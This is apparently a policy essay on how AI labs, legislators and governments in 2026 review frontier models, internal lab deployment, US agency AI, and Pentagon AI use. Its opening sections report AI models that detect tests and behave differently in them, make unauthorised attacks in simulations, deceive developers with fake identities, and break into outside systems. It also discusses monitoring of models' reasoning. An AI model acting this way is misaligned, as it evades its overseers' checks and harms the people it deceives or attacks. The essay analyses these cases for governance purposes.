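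If the model usually recognises a test and misbehaves in only one of every ten million test tasks, improving the test would help much more than running it for longer. A week of automated testing would have about a 1% chance of catching the misbehaviour, and even six months at the faster pace would have only a 29% chance.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest this problem is real. OpenAI built traps based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, but Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date".

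Less than four weeks after Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson writes that it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute still found the attacks worrying because the model didn't always detect this with certainty and also attacked targets it had described as real.

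The two sets of results are consistent because they cover different situations. OpenAI had worked especially hard on making Astra respect explicit restrictions, and its own tests measured whether Astra did. In the extra weeks, OpenAI may well have fixed the behaviour that caused the Hugging Face break-in without fixing related behaviour that its tests didn't cover.

One of the main ways developers check a model is by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that this method was becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026). If that continues, a lab could spend the same number of weeks testing each model and learn less about each one.

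One reason Jain gave for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra was that it had become worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. That standard is practical because a lab can run the same tests on both models. But GPT-6 Astra was the model that had worried the UK institute. A lab that only checks whether a model is worse than the last one can come to accept serious faults, as NASA did with the shuttle's seals.

### Why the labs slowed down in 2026

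The table compares five decisions with some of the possible reasons for the change.

| Decision | Public incident shortly before | Staff complaints or departures | Main rival slowing down | Tests found a reason to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week (2024) | No | Yes | No | None reported |
| OpenAI gives testers of o3 days (2025) | No | Yes | No | None reported |
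| OpenAI slows Astra (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Had called for a slowdown | Yes |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November 2026) | Not the reason, according to Amodei | Yes | Yes | No, training hadn't begun |

Staff pressure can't explain the difference by itself, because it was present in all five cases. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on long-term safety, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Other senior safety staff had left by August 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought even more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Staff may have had more influence in 2026 because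 they could point to real break-ins.

Rivals' restraint doesn't explain OpenAI's first pause either, since Anthropic was publicly refusing to pause at the time. But such restraint may have made the later delays easier. Amodei called for a slowdown about two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's decision reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by waiting in November. The White House was pushing against a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

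The timing of public incidents fits OpenAI's decisions better. Both of its training pauses followed a public incident, the second within hours of its disclosure. An incident makes it easier to trace harm back to the lab, so the lab can expect to bear more of the consequences of the next one. By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). But Anthropic didn't pause that month, even though it had also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. It had given those models internet access by mistake, so it could treat the problem as a set-up error.

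Test results most directly explain the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, since Jain could name two specific ways the model had become worse. In the GPT-4o case, staff expected a pass, and a short test produced nothing that would justify missing the launch date. Managers probably find it much easier to shorten a test than to ignore a clear failure. If so, pressure to launch does harm mainly before the results arrive, by limiting what testers have time to look for.

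The companies' plans to list on the stock market could have pushed them either way, since a company preparing to list wants to avoid a scandal but also wants new products and rising sales. Investors seem to have reacted badly to talk of unsafe models, as Jackson noted just after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement. Anthropic raised $81bn from its listing in November and announced its delay less than two weeks later, when the news could no longer reduce the proceeds. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with its own listing still ahead.

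## Why do AI systems used inside the labs face the least outside review?

A lab that cancels a model's release can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. This internal deployment may be worth more to the lab than selling the model, and it is the use outsiders know least about.

### What a lab gains from its own models

According to OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of their checks on training runs, but at only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000.

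At $2,400 a day, the total over 250 working days is $600,000 per researcher. OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below list prices, but some of that computing power could have served paying customers. Mink reports in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that the daily figure had passed $600 by mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. That fits Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

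None of this measures how much the research improved. OpenAI also reported that its agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this counts only running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total.

Even so, a lab has good reason to put its newest model to work early, because a research improvement can make every later model better, while a sale brings in money only once. Kwon and Casper argue that the first company to build very capable internal systems gains advantages that compound, which makes waiting for review especially damaging to a lab.

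The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the one customers get. Labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may let a model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Internal use could also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules.

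### How rules written for products miss internal use

Product rules usually assume that the danger begins when a company sells what it has developed. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of AI rules handle models that a company uses but doesn't sell. They found three gaps: the rules' scope is unclear, assessments happen only once although the systems keep changing, and regulators can't see which systems exist.

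The scope of a research exemption is unclear because the same work can be both research and ordinary business. Suppose a lab uses a model to fix its billing software and to improve the code that will train the model's successor. The lab could call the second task research and claim an exemption, even though it depends on the results. A very narrow exemption would burden real experiments, while a broad one would let the lab avoid the rules by labeling its work as research. Some laws also define deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so under those laws a model used only internally is not deployed.

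Assessments tend to happen at fixed points, such as a launch. Customers need a product to stay fairly stable, but a lab can retrain an internal system every week, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. The system may pass from experiment to everyday use without anything like a launch. Companies also mostly decide for themselves which changes are big enough to need a new assessment. Suppose a lab reassesses a system only after an update that improves it by at least 5%, and each weekly update improves it by 3%. None of the 13 updates in a quarter would trigger an assessment, but together they would make the system 47% better.

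A regulator may need to know how capable a system is and what it does to show that a law covers it, but may have no right to ask for this information until it has shown that the law applies. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Whistleblowers can speak up earlier, but they have to recognise the problem and accept a risk to their careers.

### Four sets of rules compared

The table reflects what Kwon and Casper described in January 2026. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that shows developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the AI Act. The federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025.

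| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | When does anyone look again? | What can regulators see? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, because the act covers systems that developers put into service for their "own use" | After a material change, as judged by the developer | A general description of safety processes, and serious incidents. Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
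| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" internal use, which the law doesn't define | Every quarter for internal risks, every year for the safety framework | Confidential summaries without the underlying data, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models with some link to New York | As in California | Similar summaries, a register of developers, and incidents within 72 hours |
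| Proposed federal act | Developers must take part in evaluations, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to outside release | Annual updates to Congress | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

The two state laws address internal use most directly. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around its human overseers. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a concern, while New York has no equivalent. New York makes developers register and renew every two years, so regulators at least know whom to ask. But neither state gave its regulators an independent way to check the summaries companies submit each quarter. A quarter is also a long time at current growth rates. If internal use doubles every month, it grows eightfold between reports.

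The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the bill covered the company. A developer could break the law for years with a model it never released, and officials might find out only if an employee told them.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, but one of its recitals treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think that connecting a model to internal tools would usually meet this test. A US lab might still argue that a model used only by its staff in California never entered service in the EU.

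None of these rules exempts a model because it is valuable. The gaps seem to come mainly from product law, much as the exemption for some hospital software depended on what the software did. So they are weak evidence that pressure from owners causes the lack of review. But they can produce the pattern in the inversion claim, since a public chatbot may need a published report while a stronger model used only by the lab's engineers does not. Companies also have a reason to defend the gaps when lawmakers propose to close them.

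Labs can also review their own systems. OpenAI, for example, restricted its staff's work with Astra in August 2026. Outsiders know about that restriction because OpenAI chose to announce it.

### What has changed since January 2026

Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026. In a June essay that mentioned it, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory technical testing. In November he was still proposing terms for a federal law, which he said should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Such a law would leave in place much of what California and New York require. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's proposal with approval.

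The bigger change was in Europe, where the EU's AI Office gained the power to compel developers to cooperate on 2 August 2026. Until then, it could only engage with them informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can face a fine just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

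This partly closes the information gap. The EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The new powers would probably shorten that wait, but the EU would still need to know that a model existed before asking for access.

The code of practice doesn't bind everyone, either. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed at all, according to Tech Policy Press.

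### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing in the summer of 2026. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

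Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, but she didn't name the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission told Bloomberg only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

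The companies may have a good defence, because the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Whether the exemption applies depends largely on what the companies were doing with each model at the time. Kwon and Casper read it as covering only work that comes before any deployment, internal or external. If a lab already relied on a model for its everyday work, the model was arguably deployed, and later tests would fall outside the exemption. The act has a separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think it covers using AI to speed up the development of commercial models.

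Under the code of practice, developers are also supposed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale, but the code applies only to models that the act already covers. A lab might therefore have no obligations under the act for a model that escaped during testing and never entered service, yet be responsible for the same escape if it later sold the model. The act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that hardly fits an accidental escape.

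The lawyers' reading seems stronger for a model that had only been tested, while the Commission's reading seems stronger for one already in use or on sale. Either way, the Commission knew to ask because the agents had reached outsiders and the labs had disclosed it. It might never have learned of a similar failure that stayed within a lab's own network.

### The case for lighter rules inside labs

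A lab knows who its employees are, can log what they do and can dismiss them, so it has less need for filters on internal systems to stop anonymous criminals from misusing a model. But an employee can still change an internal system's instructions, carelessly or on purpose, and the model itself may be untrustworthy even if the staff are not.

Safety research is a better reason to be cautious about new rules. Researchers need helpful-only versions to find out what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Some also deliberately build models that misbehave, to study the causes. They need access well before release, while there is still time to fix what they find. A law that delayed all internal use would delay these tests too.

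Rules that are too broad could also discourage ordinary research, particularly if scientists can't tell whether a small experiment counts as deployment. Companies also worry that trade secrets in the documents they give to a regulator could leak to competitors. Kwon and Casper take this concern seriously but point to industries that have dealt with the same problem. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. These regulators probably have a clearer idea of what to look for than an AI regulator would, so access alone might achieve less in an AI lab.

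These arguments support lighter rules for particular kinds of work more than a blanket exemption for internal use. One option in Kwon and Casper's paper is to base duties on how a system is used, including whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The last test would cover a helpful-only model in a safety experiment, so the rule would need an exception, and the lab would then decide which experiments were for safety.

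A limit on the total computing power a lab uses to run a model would be harder to evade. But a safety team could exceed the limit by testing a model millions of times, while a single agent with access to the company's most sensitive systems could stay under it.

### Reports and approvals

The simplest remedy is for risk reports to cover internal models and include the evidence for their conclusions. A lab can keep working while it writes a report, so reporting causes little delay and labs have little reason to seek an exemption. Some companies already publish reports of this kind, and the outside evaluation group METR has reviewed one of Anthropic's. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential summaries by adding test data and methods, minimum standards, and a procedure for when a report reveals a serious danger. Without that procedure, a report adds to oversight but can't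 delay or stop anything.

Requiring approval before internal use could stop a dangerous deployment, but it would also burden the lab much more, because every week of waiting would hold back the researchers who most want the new model. If approval covered the first use of any kind, it would also delay safety tests. A staged version would avoid this by letting a lab test a model in a closed environment at once, but requiring permission before the lab gives it access to training systems or private code. Amodei's comparison with aviation fits this approach quite well, since US plane makers need a special certificate even to fly an experimental aircraft.

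Deciding when a lab needs new permission would be harder, because the model keeps changing after the first approval. Kwon and Casper propose new checks when a system gains a dangerous ability or a new high-stakes use, along with continuous records that inspectors can examine. Reading those records would require someone with enough technical skill. Penalties would also need to be large enough to matter, so Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems.

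### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower, applying only to models that advance the frontier and only to research that would improve the capabilities of future AI. The company calls the wait an experiment, in a passage quoted in full in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

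The restriction is well aimed, because safety researchers can use the model from the first day. But it is doubtful that 14 days is enough, and a wait does little good if it ends on schedule whatever the tests find. OpenAI took 26 days after its first warning about Astra's hacking abilities to judge that its safeguards were good enough, so a 14-day wait starting with that warning would have ended before OpenAI had an answer.

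Häggström, who wants the race to stop, considers the promise absurdly small. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of models to improve itself to a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Lifland and colleagues put the delay to fully automated AI research at about two weeks.

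The promise also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. Better software for finding errors in training runs, for example, could make a model safer and also speed up the development of its successor. Taken literally, the promise applies only once training ends, so it may not cover work that a partly trained version does.

In the same November essay, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Reuters noted that this is much longer than Anthropic's own wait (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

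OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how far these waits might set a lab back. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points between March and October, or about 3.3 points a month. If progress were steady and came only from better models, a lab working two weeks behind would have a success rate about 1.5 points lower. At 60 to 90 days behind, the gap would be 7 to 10 points. Investors don't seem to have minded the shorter wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

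The longer wait would be hard for one company to adopt alone because its rivals are so close behind. A law could impose it on all American labs, although foreign labs could continue. If Congress created a US counterpart to the AI Office, the wait would also give that agency time to examine a model before the lab used it to develop the next one.

If the wait applied only to a "much stronger" model, a lab could still avoid it by training a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last. The rule would also be hard to enforce because outsiders can't tell whether a model is doing research or sitting idle. Regulators would need the lab's records of who used the model and for what, which is much more information than the summaries California and New York require.

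## How do governments review the AI they use for their gravest decisions?

While a government department waits for review, it may lose savings that ministers have already announced, or fall behind an enemy in a war, though it doesn't lose sales. The people exposed to its systems usually can't switch to another provider.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which the press called Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The system used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows how a government can override a legal review when it expects to save money.

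The benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would calculate that the student had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and so had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government would demand money back unless the student could prove otherwise.

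The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, went ahead anyway. When the proposal reached the cabinet a few months later, it no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. The commission concluded that the department's most senior official knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, aware that the minister wanted the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging.

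An outside law firm also advised in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but officials left its advice as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76bn from about 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

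The government had expected the scheme to save about A$4.8bn over its life. According to the commission, it saved A$406m and cost A$971m to run and then unwind, a net loss of A$565m. The government had therefore overridden the lawyers for a forecast gain that never materialised. A proper legal review would probably have exposed the flaw in the forecast too, since a government has to repay money it had no right to collect.

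Robodebt provides unusually good evidence of motive because the commission could compel officials to testify and hand over documents, but it is a single scandal. Evidence from the United States is broader because most federal agencies have to list the AI they use, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### What US agencies must do

The main rules are in Vought's 2025 memo to agencies, M-25-21. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when it is the "principal basis" for decisions about rights, safety, critical infrastructure, or access to things like housing, credit and government services. The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud.

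Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment and write an impact assessment. They must then monitor the system for harm, train the staff who operate it and keep it under human oversight. They must also give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to send feedback. Someone who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The reviewer works for the same agency and can record concerns but cannot block the deployment.

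Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document all this. They had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply, unless it qualified for one of several exceptions.

| Way out | Who decides | What the agency must publish | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | A summary with the justification | The chief AI officer must recertify it every year |
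| Finding that a presumed high-impact use isn't one | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | A summary with the justification | No set date |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies that it may go ahead | An ordinary entry in the agency's list of AI uses | When the pilot ends, with no fixed maximum |
| Use in a national security system | Nobody, because the memo doesn't apply | Nothing | No set date |

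The memo's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, however many people they affect, so a copy of Robodebt would avoid the memo's requirements without needing an exemption.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the combined federal inventory for 2025 as high-impact. That is about 12%, down from roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the fall comes from NASA, whose listed uses rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects, almost none of them high-impact.

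Most of the high-impact uses belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, Veterans Affairs reported that it had complied. It had documented safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The department with the most high-impact AI therefore also documented the most safeguards, which is evidence against the inversion claim. But a completed form is weak evidence of a test's quality. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department had published more detail about its safeguards the year before.

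Other claims of compliance looked weaker. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory showed that neither the monitoring plan nor the independent review was complete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hadn't met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use.

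Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. They include Homeland Security and Justice, which both use AI in law enforcement, where a mistake can take away someone's liberty. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out that everyone had known the deadline for a year. Agencies had also been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration.

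Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying their tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, and the EPA did it with a records system. Energy's changes were more likely corrections than attempts to avoid oversight. Both of its tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant is unlikely to be a principal basis for grave decisions. The timing still looks suspicious, because the agencies would otherwise have had to complete the safeguards or switch the tools off. The Energy Department didn't reply to FedScoop's questions.

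Agencies decided that a larger group of systems, 110 uses in all, didn't meet the definition of high-impact, even though they belonged to a category presumed to be. That is about one for every four uses they did class as high-impact. Many agencies argued that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow". Friedler thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI usually informs a person who makes the final decision. An officer who arrests someone after a face match, for example, can say that the match was only one of several reasons. Friedler suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That question is much easier to answer, but using it would put many more harmless tools under review.

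### Why are waivers so rare?

FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. One explanation is that agencies have complied. The safeguards are fairly modest, and an agency that already has an appeals process can extend it to decisions made with AI.

The other explanation is that agencies have found easier ways than a waiver to avoid the safeguards. A waiver needs the chief AI officer's own signature and a risk assessment specific to the system. The officer must also report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. An official who finds that a system isn't high-impact has to write a justification too, but never has to renew it. A pilot needs no published justification.

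The numbers fit the second explanation better, although they don't prove it. Around the deadline, agencies relabelled, rolled back or retired at least eight high-impact uses. But retiring a system does serve the rule's purpose, because the system no longer exposes people to risk. An auditor could test the two explanations by asking staff, for a sample of the 110 uses, what they do when they disagree with the AI. If they almost never overrule it, the AI is the principal basis for their decisions, regardless of what the agency wrote on the form.

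Waivers may become more common. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expects agencies to use them more as they refine their approach, and Homeland Security's new directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement.

The inventory also has no column for a system's value to its agency, so it can't show that value was the reason police uses were documented later than medical ones.

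### Where the civilian rules stop

Under the memo, 15 categories of AI use are presumed high-impact, including the use of force in an attack that could seriously injure people. But the memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command networks. The Defense Department doesn't have to contribute to the public inventory, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the safeguards for high-impact AI.

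The European Union's AI Act similarly doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the act's preamble says international law is a better framework for military AI. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the act applies to the police's use of it. But an intelligence service could run the same face-matching software as a police force without having to meet any of the act's requirements.

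Like the gaps for internal deployment, these exemptions cover a whole class of systems, and nobody wrote them to spare one valuable project from delay. But the governments that negotiated the EU's exemption also own the systems it exempts. Under the exemption, a defence ministry can deploy AI without an outside regulator's approval, so the quality of review depends on the ministry's own rules.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

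On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the plan's seven leading projects is to build AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

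Hegseth named testing, certification and security authorisation among the possible "blockers" to rapid deployment. To remove them, he ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which would meet monthly and could waive any "non-statutory" requirement. The board can't waive laws passed by Congress, but most of the detailed rules on military AI are the Pentagon's own. They include Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The strategy lists no rules as too important to waive, and it doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or set an end date for them.

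The strategy also aimed to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier couldn't forbid uses the law permits. Project leaders would report every month on how fast they were deploying, and the Pentagon's AI office would rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Hegseth asked for measures of speed, use, effect on missions and the objectivity of models, but not of errors or near misses. A manager who skipped a useful test would therefore move up the ranking at once, while any resulting problems might not appear in the monthly reports.

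In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticize the strategy but think many of the old requirements were long overdue for removal. They object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys so quickly. A single test could remain valid for years when military AI did one task and stayed the same, but a general-purpose model does many tasks and changes with each update.

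The Pentagon already uses such models in combat. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the US military used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked on the targets at once, and someone may have checked each one carefully. But fluent recommendations with exact coordinates can lead operators to trust a model too much, and faster targeting leaves them less time to notice a mistake.

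### Who checks the Pentagon's AI?

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme. The programme is supposed to make the department's AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme has few staff. The department approved ten jobs for it in 2023, including one for an ethicist, but by February 2026 only three were filled (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the programme didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of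 GAO's report. The council has no charter to set how often it must meet. In April 2026, the department still hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

Officials in four parts of the department told GAO about problems they had during the lapse that meetings would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and struggled to find out how others had done it. It also said suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models. The Marine Corps said the programme's tools weren't available on classified networks, where the gravest uses are likely to be.

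The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the lapse. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. This looks more like the understaffing that investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident found at NASA than a deliberate attempt to escape oversight. The staff shortage matters more now because the Pentagon has made waivers easier to get without rebuilding the office that might object to them.

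The chain of command is another weakness. Until August 2025, the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The Responsible AI staff therefore work under the official whose board can waive the requirements they promote. Their own division is also supposed to both build trust through rigorous testing and streamline the policies that slow adoption.

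GAO found more encouraging signs when it surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or had started to, and seven had set out specific oversight activities there or had started to. GAO warned that these answers can't be generalized to the whole department. An oversight body that exists in guidance also may not have stopped anything yet. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem.

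### The June 2026 national security memorandum

President Trump extended the push for speed to the rest of the national security agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay". They must also test their systems for reliability and security, obey the Constitution and privacy law, and keep commanders responsible for how people use AI.

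NSPM-11 replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its guidance, which had banned some uses of AI outright, such as removing human control from a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and had required extra safeguards for other high-impact uses. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. It should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". He also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons by the same deadline, and annual reviews after that.

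Whether NSPM-11 weakens oversight depends largely on those later documents, one of which is a classified annex. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks the memorandum affirms constitutional rights without protecting them (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump called for assurance without naming an office to provide it or directing any money to the work. He did set deadlines for a common set of testing methods and for a plan to build a test range, but the methods aren't due until October, so an agency that adopts a model in June can't use them.

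### The dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. The requirement followed a long dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. These contract terms worked a little like a review, since they allowed a party outside the project to stop a deployment.

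On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

The Pentagon feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of it in a sensitive mission abroad, and the company could change the model's behaviour with every new version. Anthropic replied that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely.

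Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to address sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The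 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings before.

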